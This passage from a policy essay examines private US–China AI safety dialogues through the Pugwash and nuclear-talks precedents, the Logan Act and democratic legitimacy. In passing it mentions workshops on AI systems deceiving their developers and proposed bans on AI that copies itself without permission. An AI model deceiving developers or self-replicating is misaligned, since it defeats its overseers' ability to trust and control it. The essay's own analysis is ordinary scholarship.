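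The story about Topchiev rests on Rotblat's word, given forty years after the event. If accurate, it is good evidence against the charge that Moscow controlled Pugwash, but weaker evidence against the milder charge that Soviet delegates repeated propaganda at the meetings, which Rotblat partly accepted. The Western leaders knew how Moscow selected and debriefed its delegates, so they could allow for the propaganda. They also saw an advantage in the delegates' ties to the Kremlin, since people close to it could take a message there. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista called this the "paradox of state strength". Soviet scientists had less freedom to criticize their government than Western scientists did, but they could reach its leaders more easily. Defenders of the AI dialogues make much the same case for meeting Chinese participants who have official ties.

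Congressional pressure from people who wanted to discredit Pugwash also made it less open to everyone else, probably unintentionally. In the summer of 1960, with a presidential election approaching, several American scientists withdrew from the Moscow conference. Wiesner told Pugwash's committee that they feared being "attacked at home". The committee postponed the conference until after the election, kept its meetings private until further notice and forbade participants to publicize them without consulting it. This doesn't mean legislators should have left the scientists alone, but a congressional committee that mainly wants names to denounce is unlikely to get candid explanations.

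### Did Pugwash help bring about the test ban?

The Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Governments had been negotiating a test ban since 1958. The hardest problem was verification. An underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union thought the inspectors would be spies.

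Sachse gives Pugwash some of the credit for the treaty. Drawing on Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), she argues that the Moscow conference and those after it strengthened personal contacts between Kennedy's advisers and their Soviet counterparts. Wiesner, for example, got to know Evgenii Fedorov, who had led the Soviet experts at the 1958 Geneva talks. These contacts helped keep the effort to reach a treaty going through the crises over Berlin and Cuba.

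The participants also contributed a specific idea. At the London conference of September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, which people called "black boxes", as a way to reduce the need for inspectors. In December Khrushchev told Kennedy that he would accept a few such stations and two or three inspections a year. Kennedy's negotiators wanted more inspections, and the two governments never agreed on a number. They signed a treaty that left underground tests out altogether, so the best-known technical proposal from Pugwash concerned the part of the ban that they dropped. (A private agreement of 1986 later put American seismic monitors on Soviet soil.)

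Paul Rubinson, a historian of American scientists and the Cold War, is more critical. As Sachse summarizes his argument, scientists on both sides, including those at Pugwash, helped keep the logic of deterrence dominant and so helped make a comprehensive ban impossible. Rubinson and Evangelista could both be right, because the same experts may have made a partial ban easier to reach while making it harder to imagine a comprehensive one.

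Kennedy and Khrushchev also had other channels. Kraft and Sachse cite Allen Pietrobon's research on Norman Cousins, an American who carried messages between the two leaders from October 1962 until the month the treaty was signed. The leaders had also just come close to war over Cuba and had little need for physicists to explain why an agreement would be useful.

Sachse also wonders whether Pugwash might have helped the Paris summit of May 1960 succeed if the Moscow conference had taken place that April, as first planned. This seems doubtful. The summit collapsed because Khrushchev demanded an apology for an American spy plane that Soviet forces had shot down, and agreement among scientists on seismographs would not have resolved that dispute. Pugwash probably helped the negotiators understand each other and keep talking, but there is little evidence that the treaty depended on it.

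### Did it help bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty?

The case for Pugwash's influence on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is stronger. The treaty strictly limited each side's defenses against the other's missiles. The argument for limiting even defensive weapons is that a country facing them has a reason to build more missiles to overwhelm them, and its rival then has a reason to do the same. If both countries build defenses, they may end up with more weapons and be no safer.

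American scientists made the argument to Soviet colleagues at a Pugwash conference in India in 1964 but did not convince them. Premier Alexei Kosygin also rejected it angrily when Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, put it to him in June 1967. Five years later, the Soviet government signed a treaty based on it. Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists who had heard the case through Pugwash and related meetings came to accept it and then pressed it on their own leaders. Bernd Kubbig, a German political scientist who studied the treaty in 1996, called the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers". He also examined a smaller Soviet–American study group on disarmament, which grew out of Pugwash and could go into more detail.

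This is close to the kind of evidence that is missing for the AI dialogues. The idea was unusual, Soviet officials were on record as rejecting it, and historians can trace a route by which it reached them. But there are other possible explanations for the Soviet change of position. The Soviet defense system around Moscow was expensive and didn't work well, and American plans to build a defense gave Soviet leaders something to bargain over. McNamara had also presented the argument through an official channel, so Moscow could have heard it without Pugwash. Pugwash scientists probably made the idea familiar to Soviet experts earlier than officials would have, which may have shortened the argument inside the Soviet government, though nobody can say by how much.

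The archives make it hard to be more precise about either treaty. Kraft and Sachse point out that Pugwash's leaders preferred to settle sensitive business in conversation, partly because they worried about espionage, and that many government records on nuclear policy remain classified. They suggest treating Pugwash's long survival as a sign that governments found it useful. That is a weak test, because governments may tolerate a cheap and harmless forum for decades without learning much from it.

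### The talks with Chinese nuclear scientists

AI dialogues with China have a closer precedent than Pugwash. In 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences, a private body that Congress chartered in 1863 to advise the government, set up a Committee on International Security and Arms Control. The committee first met with Soviet scientists, and in 1988 it began regular talks with the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, which included people from China's nuclear weapons program. Several of the Americans had also worked on weapons or advised presidents about them.

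In the 1990s, American weapons laboratories worked with their Chinese counterpart on subjects such as how to guard and account for nuclear material. Unlike the Academy's talks, this was an official program, run and funded by the American government.

In May 1999 a House select committee chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox published the declassified version of its report on Chinese espionage. The Cox Report accused China of stealing design information on the most advanced American nuclear warheads and described scientific visits and exchanges as one way China collected secrets. The government had approved and funded the laboratory program, but that gave it little protection once legislators suspected that secrets had leaked, and the program did not survive the controversy.

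In December 1999, a group at Stanford University published an assessment that found many errors and unsupported conclusions in the report. One member of the group, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, had chaired the Academy's committee. He therefore had an interest in defending exchanges, but he also knew better than most people what they involved.

The Academy's relationship with the Chinese scientists lasted longer. In 2008 the two groups published a joint English–Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms, a modest result for twenty years of contact. The Brookings–Tsinghua participants later produced something similar on AI, which suggests that such groups may find it easier to agree on definitions than on policies. Unlike a new AI dialogue, the Academy's committee had the advantage of belonging to an institution with an official advisory role and a long record, so a suspicious legislator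 knew whom to ask about it.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Defenders of the AI dialogues can fairly cite Pugwash as evidence that unelected experts from rival states can hold useful discussions even when one delegation is under close political control. The comparison is less reassuring in other respects.

The most obvious difference is in who could gain financially. Eaton owned coal, steel and railway interests and favored trade with the Soviet Union, so he may have hoped to profit from better relations, but the scientists themselves were not selling the weapons they discussed. Some participants in the AI dialogues work for companies whose revenue depends on the rules under discussion, so participants as well as funders can have conflicts of interest. Pugwash's problem was also easier to solve, because the committee could stop taking Eaton's money, whereas an organizer who excludes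 company staff loses people who know how the most advanced models behave. The organizers of the Geneva company talks have published nothing like the account that the American Pugwash members eventually gave of Eaton's contributions.

Secrets also had different owners in 1957. Governments owned the designs of nuclear weapons, decided who could see them and could prosecute anyone who passed them on. Rotblat and Rabinowitch worked in radiation biology and biophysics, far from military applications, and could have given away few current secrets. Much of the valuable knowledge about advanced AI now belongs to private companies. An engineer who describes a training method to a Chinese colleague may break an employment contract or an export rule even if the information was never classified. Governments therefore depend more on employers to prevent such leaks than they did in 1957.

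The officials who listened to Pugwash understood nuclear weapons fairly well, because their governments had built them and employed experts who could check what the scientists said. Outside scientists could still embarrass them. After the American test at Bikini in 1954, Rotblat worked out from the fallout that the bomb had a third stage that greatly increased its radioactivity, which American authorities were trying to conceal from the public. The government already knew about the third stage, whereas an AI company may learn what its model can do before any government does. National AI safety institutes narrow this gap by testing models themselves. But an official who hears a proposal from an AI dialogue may still be less able to judge it than Wiesner was to judge a seismic station, which makes good advice more valuable and bad advice harder to detect.

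Finally, Pugwash could feed ideas into formal negotiations. By the time the scientists met in Moscow, diplomats had been working on a test ban for about two years and could examine a technical idea and reject it. The official US–China dialogue on AI lapsed after its first meeting in May 2024 and resumed only in September 2026, as part of trade talks, and no treaty on AI is under negotiation. Private proposals on AI therefore have fewer official channels, and those that officials adopt may face fewer checks. Senators questioned officials about both the test ban and the missile treaty before the Senate approved them, by 80 votes to 19 in 1963 and 88 to 2 in 1972. If American officials turn a private proposal on AI into a protocol or a joint statement with Beijing, the Senate may never vote on it.

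## Does the Logan Act forbid these dialogues?

Senator Dodd threatened Cyrus Eaton with the Logan Act, and Americans who talk to foreign governments are still threatened with it. The Act forbids less than its reputation suggests. Scientists who meet Chinese colleagues to discuss how to make AI safer are probably not breaking it, but an American who privately urged Chinese officials to resist US policy might be. This reading is tentative because no court has ever convicted anyone under the Act, and judges have rarely had to decide what it means.

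### George Logan's trip to Paris

In 1798 the United States and France were close to war. France had authorized the seizure of American merchant ships, its foreign minister, Talleyrand, had insulted President John Adams's envoys, and the two navies were fighting in the Caribbean. George Logan, a Philadelphia doctor and Quaker, sailed to France to try to settle the dispute himself. He carried a letter from Thomas Jefferson, who was both vice president and leader of the opposition. The French government, which already wanted to ease tensions, welcomed Logan, lifted an embargo on American ships and freed American sailors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conducting Foreign Relations Without Authority* (2015).

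Adams and his party, the Federalists, were furious. They thought Logan had shown the French that they could either negotiate with Adams or wait for his opponents to win the election of 1800. Logan insisted that he had only wanted to prevent a war and had never claimed any public authority. Congress passed a bill against such missions anyway, and Adams signed it on 30 January 1799.

In the debate, Representative N. Smith, who supported the bill, addressed what is now a common defense of track two, that governments can ignore whatever private people propose. He conceded that the government wouldn't have to adopt a private treaty. But he said officials would be "obliged to sit down and form an opinion" on it, so private citizens would decide what the executive spent its time on. Smith was worried about the president's control of negotiations, not about what voters knew.

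### What prosecutors would have to prove

Prosecutors would have to prove every part of the offense. A US citizen without "authority of the United States" must have communicated, directly or indirectly, with a foreign government or one of its officers or agents. The citizen must also have intended either to influence the foreign government in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American "measures". The penalty is a fine, up to three years in prison, or both.

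The fullest official interpretation is the Justice Department's *The Logan Act* (2020), an opinion that Steven Engel signed on 18 December as head of the Office of Legal Counsel. His office advises the president and federal agencies, so the opinion guides prosecutors but doesn't bind judges. The department did not put it online until 17 January 2025, according to its *Office of Legal Counsel* page. The Geneva company talks and three of the four IDAIS meetings took place between those dates, when the Americans who attended had no easy way to find out how the government interpreted a criminal law that applied to them.

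The law applies only to American citizens, so a Canadian scientist or Chinese professor can't commit the offense alone, though prosecutors could charge either one with helping an American commit it.

The authority has to come from the executive branch, because the Justice Department reads the Constitution as giving diplomacy to the president. Permission can be informal. Officials have sometimes given it expressly and sometimes implied it by inviting a person to join an official mission or by approving a passport or visa for a stated purpose. An ordinary passport presumably wouldn't be enough, since officials issue it without approving any particular trip.

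It is less clear whether silence counts as permission when officials know about a trip. The law professors Hemel and Posner (2017) argue in *The Logan Act and its Limits* that it does, provided the officials know the nature and purpose of the contacts. They cite a visit to Cuba by Senators George McGovern and John Sparkman. The State Department said in 1975 that it had not encouraged the senators to go but was fully informed and had validated their passports. On this view, the Americans at the Geneva company talks were fairly safe if the White House knew about the talks beforehand, as an unnamed attendee claimed. But in the Justice Department's examples of permission, an official usually did something, such as approving a passport, so knowledge alone may not be enough.

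A message has to be directed at a foreign government or official to count as communication under the Logan Act, so publishing an opinion doesn't count, even if officials in Beijing read it. The Justice Department also excludes open letters, unless the circumstances suggest that the writer was trying to start an exchange. Hemel and Posner would exclude every one-sided message, but the department disagrees. The law covers anyone who "commences" a correspondence, so a private message to an official may count even if the official never replies.

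### What counts as a dispute or a measure

A subject is not a dispute under the Act merely because people argue about it. In 1962 the Justice Department advised that Americans could negotiate privately for the release of prisoners whom Cuba had captured in the Bay of Pigs invasion. The U.S. and Cuban governments had no dispute about the prisoners and were not negotiating over them.

But a dispute doesn't have to be hostile. Charles Warren, an assistant attorney general, wrote in 1915 that the term covered every question then under negotiation or in official correspondence between the two governments. The 2020 opinion's reading is similar, since even friendly negotiators can have competing interests. Once there is a specific dispute, an intent to interfere in the negotiations is enough, "whether to help or to hinder", so it makes no difference if the citizen means well.

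The official AI dialogue that began in September 2026 has therefore increased the legal risk somewhat. An American who presses Chinese officials to accept a particular text for the planned incident channel now comes closer to breaking the law than one who did so in 2025, before the official talks resumed. The same proposal would also be more useful now. Hemel and Posner would probably be less concerned, because they think a dispute requires conflicting claims, not just tension.

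"Measures" also have to be concrete. In Waldron v. British Petroleum, a 1964 civil case, the judge looked for a clearly stated American policy and did not accept officials' opinions as a substitute. US export controls on chips would easily qualify, but Trump's plan for "joint guardrails" with Xi probably wouldn't, at least until the guardrails are defined.

Prosecutors would find intent the hardest part to prove. Robert Harper, a congressman who supported the bill in 1799, imagined Talleyrand inviting him to supper and asking what he thought of relations between France and the United States. Harper said he could call French policy unwise without breaking the law, because he wouldn't be trying to interfere. Much of the conversation in track-two dialogues resembles the one Harper described. But participants who tell their funders that the meetings shape policy would have some trouble denying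 that they meant to influence anyone.

Richard Nixon's private visit to China in 1976, after he had left office, is a useful precedent. Senator Barry Goldwater accused him of violating the Logan Act, but the State Department replied that it knew of no basis for believing that Nixon had acted with the forbidden intent, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a former president could meet China's leaders without appearing to have that intent, a reasonable prosecutor is unlikely to charge a computer scientist who wants to compare safety tests.

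The Act also exempts citizens who ask a foreign government to redress an injury. An American company that believed hackers in China had stolen its AI model could presumably complain to the Chinese government without first asking the U.S. government. The exemption wouldn't cover a general discussion of AI risk.

### When is a state-employed scientist an "agent"?

Many of the Chinese participants work for state universities, and the Justice Department's opinion doesn't define "agent". Hemel and Posner would limit the term to people clearly acting on a government's behalf, partly on the principle that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. They would count an envoy on a diplomatic mission as an agent, but not a reporter for the state-owned BBC. According to The Ritz Herald's *Justice Department Warns of Prison Risk for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, the separate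 laws on foreign-agent registration use a similar idea, "direction or control".

On this reading, a Tsinghua professor doesn't become an agent just because the state pays her salary. She probably does become one if a ministry gives her a proposal to deliver and asks her to bring back the answer. Many cases fall in between. For example, a professor may need official permission to attend and have to report what she heard, yet be free to say what she thinks. Those facts alone probably wouldn't make her an agent, particularly if the Americans took her for an independent scholar.

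Some other participants are closer to the government. The China Center for Information Industry Development is under a ministry, so its staff may well count as officers or agents. The International Department formally belongs to the Communist Party, not the state, but that distinction may not protect an American who met its officials, because federal criminal law defines a foreign government broadly enough to include a "faction" within a country.

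The Act also covers indirect communication, so the professor's status matters less. An American who asks her to pass a proposal to a minister may be communicating with the minister even if she is no one's agent. This risk is realistic because organizers invite Chinese scholars partly for their access to leaders.

### Four hypothetical cases

*Case A: Scientists publish a joint statement.* Suppose American and Chinese scientists call on all governments to prohibit AI systems that copy themselves without permission. The Act doesn't forbid this, because a published statement is general advocacy. If the Americans then present the text to senior Chinese officials, as IDAIS participants did in Beijing and Shanghai, they are communicating with a foreign government. They probably still aren't violating the Act, since asking every country to adopt the same rule doesn't amount to interfering in a specific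 dispute or defeating an American policy. Their legal position would be weaker if US negotiators had just rejected that rule in official talks and the scientists urged Chinese officials to insist on it.

*Case B: A think tank discusses AI risk with professors at a state university.* The participants discuss how an AI failure might start a military crisis. The professors speak for themselves and nobody is trying to change a government's position in a dispute, so the discussion is lawful. It would become legally riskier if the two groups drafted terms for a matter under official negotiation and the Americans asked the professors to get a ministry's agreement. A shared glossary like the one from Brookings and Tsinghua carries much less risk.

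*Case C: A company employee urges a Chinese official to resist US export controls.* The employee, an American citizen, has no permission from the executive branch. She tells an official at China's Commerce Ministry to reject any AI agreement that leaves the chip controls in place, hoping to force Washington to drop them. This looks like a violation because the controls are a concrete measure, the listener is a government official, and the employee wants to defeat the controls. Hemel and Posner similarly think Barack Obama would clearly have violated the Act if he had used a 2017 trip, on which he met the French president, to urge European leaders to retaliate against the United States for leaving the Paris climate agreement. They don't suggest that he did.

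The same employee could lawfully publish an article calling the controls foolish, or ask Congress to repeal them. The delegates to the National Committee's digital-economy dialogue did something similar in 2025 when they publicly recommended replacing broad chip restrictions with permits for some uses. Asking Washington to change a policy doesn't defeat it. It would be much harder to defend a delegate who privately advised Beijing to withhold cooperation until Washington gave in.

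*Case D: A former official carries a message at the White House's request.* A presidential adviser calls a retired general and asks her to find out whether Beijing would accept limits on AI in nuclear command. The general has authority, so she doesn't violate the Logan Act, even if the trip is secret and the message contradicts what the president says in public. The retired officers who went to Beijing in November 2023 were in roughly this position, if Pentagon and White House officials did ask them to probe Chinese intentions. But the permission presumably covers only what the adviser asked for. If the general also offers to get the chip controls lifted, she may be acting without authority.

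### Two indictments and no convictions

Grand juries have indicted two people under the Act. One was Francis Flournoy, a Kentucky farmer indicted in 1803 after writing a newspaper article in favor of a separate western nation allied with France. He apparently fled, and the case went no further. The Justice Department now thinks he didn't break the law, because he was expressing an opinion to the public.

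That year the government also looked into several prominent American lawyers for writing legal opinions that Spain used to resist paying American citizens for lost ships. James Madison, then secretary of state, thought they had violated the Act, and a Senate committee favored prosecution if the attorney general found enough evidence. The full Senate never acted. The lawyers had only answered a question about law, so the episode is a warning to experts who assume that technical advice is harmless.

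In 1852 a grand jury indicted Jonas Levy for writing to Mexico's president to urge him to reject a treaty with the United States. (The Congressional Research Service's *The Logan Act* dates the case to 1853, but newspapers reported his arrest in February 1852.) The treaty would have let a group of Americans build a railway across Mexico, and Levy wanted to build his own. Like the employee in Case C, he had a commercial reason to oppose his government's policy. Prosecutors dropped the case after the Mexican president refused to share the letter. Prosecutors would face the same difficulty with a private conversation in Beijing, because they could hardly expect a Chinese official to testify.

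The State Department used the Act differently in 1917, shortly after the United States entered the First World War. It denied passports to Americans who wanted to attend a socialist peace conference in Stockholm, and Secretary of State Robert Lansing warned that going would violate the Act. But the department said it wouldn't invoke the Act against unofficial conferences that discussed "peace in the abstract" and didn't try to interfere in the final terms of the war. It objected to Stockholm partly because some delegates had "at least a quasi-official status" from enemy governments.

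Lansing's distinction fits the AI dialogues quite well. A workshop on why AI systems deceive their developers resembles a discussion of peace in the abstract. A meeting where Chinese delegates with official backing bargain over the incident channel looks more like Stockholm. But the United States isn't at war with China, and Lansing's department was deciding who could have a passport, which requires meeting a much lower standard than proving a crime.

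The best-known recent case concerns John Kerry, a former secretary of state. Kerry admitted in September 2018 that he had met Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, "three or four times" about the nuclear agreement that Trump had abandoned. He said he had tried to find out what Iran might be willing to do. He has a good defense if he only asked questions, but a weaker one if he advised Iran on how to resist American policy.

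Senator Marco Rubio asked the Justice Department that month to determine whether Kerry had violated the Logan Act, Proto Thema (2018) reported. Prosecutors may already have been looking into Kerry's conduct. Geoffrey Berman, the former US attorney in Manhattan, later wrote in a book that Justice Department officials ordered him to investigate Kerry after Trump tweeted criticism of Kerry's "possibly illegal" conduct, according to a New York Times report cited by Media Matters, a liberal watchdog. The referral reportedly dates from 2018, but this rests on Berman's account, and no indictment followed. In May 2019 Trump still said Kerry should be prosecuted but complained that "my people don't want to do anything", according to The Algemeiner's *Trump Calls for Former Secretary of State Kerry to be Prosecuted* (2019).

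People are sometimes accused of violating the Logan Act without evidence of a negotiation. In May 2026, several Trump supporters accused Obama of violating it after he met Canada's prime minister in Toronto. Hindustan Times' *Why Obama's Canada visit, Carney meeting is not a Logan Act violation* reported that he had gone there to give a speech at a think tank and found no evidence that he had negotiated anything.

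### Is the Act constitutional, and can anyone enforce it fairly?

Critics have called the Act vague since before it passed. Albert Gallatin, a Republican congressman, described the original resolution as "perfectly vague and uncertain". The judge in the Waldron case doubted that the words "defeat" and "measures" were clear enough for a criminal law, though he didn't have to decide. The Justice Department replies that other criminal laws use the same words, and that nobody can violate the Act by accident because prosecutors must prove intent. It adds that a law can be valid even if it's unclear whether it covers some borderline cases.

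This is a good reply to the employee in Case C, who knows exactly which policy she wants to defeat. It is less helpful to a scholar drafting procedures for AI incidents. She does want to influence both governments, so the intent requirement does little to reassure her, and she can't tell whether her subject has become a "dispute".

In 1978 a Justice Department task force called the Logan Act "quite possibly unconstitutional", though it admitted that it had not studied the question thoroughly, and the department supported repeal at the time. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted to drop the Act from the criminal code along with other archaic offenses. Senator James Allen objected that without it every man or woman in the country "would be a secretary of state", and Kennedy dropped the proposal.

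On free speech, the Justice Department relies mainly on Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project, a 2010 Supreme Court decision. The court let Congress forbid Americans to train or advise foreign terrorist organizations, even for peaceful purposes, because Americans could still say what they liked independently. The department argues that the Logan Act likewise leaves people free to criticize American policy in public, and restricts only what they say to foreign governments for a forbidden purpose.

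The comparison is somewhat strained. The court was dealing with designated terrorist groups and stressed the urgency of fighting terrorism, whereas the Logan Act covers every foreign government, including friendly ones. The department also considered only whether the Act is valid in general and left open whether a particular prosecution might violate the First Amendment. A scientist on trial for discussing safety tests would have a much better argument than someone who had encouraged Beijing to resist export controls.

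Selective enforcement is the more practical worry. Hemel and Posner write that people have used the Act to "tar (though never to jail)" their political opponents. They also argued that Michael Flynn, Trump's first national security adviser, violated it before Trump took office by asking Russia to veto a United Nations resolution. Reason's *The Logan Act Is Awful* dismissed the accusations against Flynn's side and Kerry as attempts to use a bad law against political enemies.

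The Justice Department answers that only Congress can repeal a law, however long prosecutors have ignored it, and that courts judge claims of selective prosecution under ordinary equal protection rules. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the Act has expired, but it gives little assurance that officials will apply it evenly. Hemel and Posner took some comfort in the absence of politicized prosecutions up to 2017, but there is less reason for comfort now. Ford (2026), in *How Trump Uses Dormant Laws to Amass Power*, urged Congress to repeal outdated laws after the president planned to revive a long-disused court for wartime privateering.

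Hemel and Posner also point out that prosecutors have only five years to bring a charge, and think this limit reduces the risk of political revenge. But a presidential term lasts four years, so people who held talks with one administration's tacit consent can still face charges under the next. For the Geneva company talks, the five years end in July and October 2028. Prosecutors would have to prove that the participants lacked authority, which is some protection, but participants could not rely much on unrecorded consent from an official who has since left the White House.

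### Whose power does the Act protect?

The Logan Act protects the president's control over diplomacy. Voters and members of Congress can't enforce it, even if they think a private meeting gave too much away. In 2010 a federal court dismissed a private citizen's lawsuit over alleged violations because he had not been personally injured. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court said that only the State Department is aggrieved when someone breaks the Act, and that only the attorney general can bring a criminal case.

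Congress could have involved itself more when it debated the Logan Act in 1799. One member proposed that the president use only people "appointed under the Constitution" to communicate with foreign governments, which would have excluded informal envoys, but the House left the wording unchanged. Congress has since restricted some official contacts with China through other laws, but the Logan Act still doesn't require the president to tell anyone whom he has authorized or why.

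Elected legislators may have less freedom under the Act than private citizens who have the president's approval. The Justice Department accepts that members of Congress may gather information abroad but says they need the executive's permission to negotiate. On its reading, a senator who negotiated AI rules in Beijing against the president's wishes could be committing a crime, while a retired general could lawfully do the same at the president's request, even if Congress and the public never found out. Some lawyers dispute this reading, and the Federalist Society's *The Logan Act* suggests that members of Congress might have "authority of the United States" when carrying out their legislative duties, even without the president's approval.

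## Do private participants need democratic authorization?

An American who has the president's permission satisfies the Logan Act even if no voter ever hears about her trip. Critics who want track-two participants to have democratic authorization are therefore asking for more than the law does, and they need a moral argument for it. It goes roughly like this:

- Decisions about AI risk affect everyone.
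- People who shape a decision should have a mandate from those it affects, or at least answer to them.
- Track-two participants shape decisions about AI risk.
- They have no mandate from the people affected and don't answer to them.

If all of this is true, something is wrong with the dialogues even when the participants give good advice. The argument fails unless participants shape decisions. Critics seldom spell out that claim, and the evidence for it is patchy, but suppose it is sometimes true.

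### Who is affected, and who shapes a decision?

An AI catastrophe could harm people anywhere, so the most serious decisions about AI risk affect everyone. But much of what the participants discuss has narrower effects. A permit scheme for advanced chips mostly affects the companies that make and buy them, and a glossary may matter only to the people who use it.

The idea that affected people should have a say has wide support. The political theorist Montanaro, in *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives*, describes it as central to most contemporary democratic theories. It is less clear that everyone who shapes a decision needs authorization from the people it affects. A columnist who changes a senator's mind and an economist whose forecast worries the Treasury both shape decisions. Hardly anyone thinks they need a mandate, and requiring one would make a country less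 democratic. Critics have to explain why a scientist who meets officials in Beijing is different. Their best answer is probably that she has access most people lack and can tell officials what experts in the rival country would accept.

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2005) distinguishes two models of accountability that critics tend to confuse. Under the "delegation" model, powerful people answer to whoever gave them their power. Under the "participation" model, they answer to whoever their actions affect. Voters belong to both groups, because they choose their officials and live under the laws those officials make. The distinction matters in track two dialogues because nobody gave the participants any power, so nobody can take it back, but the people affected may include most of the world.

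Participants may have to answer for their conduct even if no one gave them authority. Grant and Keohane point out that companies, non-governmental organizations and even states mostly acquired their power without anyone delegating it to them, and that they can still abuse it.

Most participants have no mandate. One exception is the retired officers who went to Beijing in November 2023, apparently at the request of people who worked for an elected president. Voters didn't know about the request, but they don't know about most of what diplomats do either.

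Scientists can also accept an official mandate and keep their independence. The governments that met at Bletchley in 2023 commissioned a regular report on AI safety, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content. Their task was to synthesize the evidence, however, and governments would probably be slower to commission scientists who might go to Beijing and propose rules that those governments oppose.

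### Free speech and the choice of options

Liberals can argue that a scientist who joins a dialogue in Beijing needs no mandate, just as a newspaper columnist needs none. On this view, citizens of a free country may speak, meet whom they like and advise anyone who will listen. Officials who adopt the advice make the decision and remain answerable for it.

A strong objection to requiring authorization beforehand is that the executive branch would usually grant it. A scientist who thought both governments were being reckless would need permission from one of them to say so to colleagues in the other country. Congress could grant permission instead, but its members would be tempted to choose experts who already agreed with them.

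The reply is weaker on what happens after officials take the advice. Voters can punish officials for taking bad advice only if they find out about it and the officials still need their votes. Trump is in his second term and can't run again, so voters could punish only his party. Chinese officials who take up a Western scientist's idea don't face competitive elections.

Critics can also reply, without disputing anything liberals say about free speech, that people who decide which options reach an official can control much of the outcome even though the official makes the final choice. Suppose American and Chinese experts are discussing how their governments should handle a dangerous AI incident. The governments could tell only each other, tell the public as well, or let outside inspectors in. The Chinese participants can't accept inspectors and some company staff in the group dislike publicity,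 so the group recommends that the governments tell only each other. An American official adopts the plan and defends it before Congress as better than no plan. She has answered for her choice, but nobody asks her about telling the public, because nobody in Congress knows that the experts considered and dropped that option.

A text can reach officials quickly. The IDAIS red lines reached senior Chinese officials before the two-day meeting in Beijing ended, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement published six days later.

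The rejoinder is weaker when an official has many competing proposals and doesn't depend on any one of them. Washington produces plenty of proposals about AI, but far fewer that Chinese experts have also accepted. The worry about narrowed options is therefore more serious for a joint draft on AI incidents than for a general appeal to fund safety research. A mandate wouldn't remove that worry, because participants chosen by Congress could also drop options in private, and they might find it easier to present what was left as settled.

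### When does speaking become representing?

The liberal reply treats participants as advisers. It is harder to defend if they are speaking for other people.

*The Representative Claim*, by the political theorist Saward (2006), argues that elections are only one way to become a representative. Representation begins, in his view, when someone makes a claim with five parts. A *maker* tells an *audience* that a *subject* stands for an *object*, which is the maker's picture of a *referent*. In one of his examples, someone claims that the musician Bono (the subject) symbolizes the needs of debt-ridden societies (the object) to Western politicians (the audience). The referent is the actual societies, which may be quite different from the maker's picture of them and aren't the audience the maker is trying to convince.

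The IDAIS statements fit this scheme fairly well. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* quotes the signatories' statement from Beijing that "Humanity again needs to co-ordinate to avert a catastrophe." The signatories are the makers, and they present themselves as people who understand what humanity needs. The object is a humanity that needs governments to coordinate, and the referent is billions of people with many different priorities. The main audience is governments. The claim is implicit, since the signatories didn't write that they represented anyone. Saward thinks implicit claims usually rest on familiar ideas, and the idea that experts know what will work for everyone else is familiar.

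This is a very broad notion of representation. It would also cover a doctor who says that children need vaccines, and it would be odd to ask who elected her. In *Who Elected Oxfam?*, Montanaro offers a more useful version, arguing that people who appoint themselves represent others only once the relevant decision-makers recognize their claim, whether or not the claim is legitimate. The World Bank, for example, included Oxfam in its discussions of debt relief as a representative of the world's poor.

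By this test, a scientist who tells a Chinese vice minister that current safety tests miss deceptive behavior is giving advice. If she presents a red line as what Western scientists want, and he believes her, she is representing them, at least in that meeting. Saying that she attends in a personal capacity may not help much, because she still holds her titles. The FAR.AI page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Bengio as a professor and as chair of the report that governments commissioned, so an official could easily read his signature as more than personal.

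Saward, in *Making Representations*, suggests that a claim gains some democratic legitimacy if an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. This test works reasonably well for statements made in the name of science, because other scientists can read them and object. The Venice signatories wrote that "experts agree" AI that rivals human intelligence is likely in the coming decades, according to Futurism. Some experts are less sure, including, by Ryan Hass's account, the Chinese participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. A survey could show how widely experts agree with the Venice claim. In their first statement, IDAIS participants had used the safer words "we believe" when they warned of an existential risk, according to the text in Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

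Claims in the name of humanity are harder to test, because nobody can accept them on humanity's behalf. We can safely assume that nearly everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, so that part of the claim hardly needs acceptance. But people who agree on that can still disagree about what to give up for it. Under the Venice proposal to tie market access to safety rules, a software company in a poor country might reasonably fear losing its customers more than it fears losing control of AI. The signatories can appeal to a shared interest in survival, but that doesn't show that humanity agrees with them about market access.

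*Making representations*, a commentary on Saward's work, raises the puzzle of what anyone could check a claim against if the people who claim to represent a group also create it. The problem seems less serious here than it would be for a new national movement. The people whom an AI disaster could kill exist whether or not IDAIS mentions them, and researchers could ask at least some of them what they think.

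Saward also worries that speaking for people can silence them. An official who believes she has already heard what humanity needs has less reason to consult a trade union or a government in Africa.

### Who can hold a participant to account?

Participants without a mandate can still answer to somebody, and the fear of having to do so can prevent an abuse. Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics:

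- *Hierarchical:* superiors can demote or remove a subordinate.
- *Supervisory:* one organization oversees another, as states oversee the World Bank.
- *Fiscal:* funders can demand reports or stop paying.
- *Legal:* courts can require people to justify their conduct under formal rules.
- *Market:* investors and consumers can take their money elsewhere.
- *Peer:* counterparts can refuse to cooperate.
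- *Public reputational:* other people can think less of someone, which matters even where nothing else works.

An earlier version of the list included elections. Grant and Keohane left them out because they considered them irrelevant to today's global institutions.

They were writing mainly about organizations, so the mechanisms need some adjustment for individuals. The table shows who could use each mechanism against three kinds of participant in the AI dialogues.

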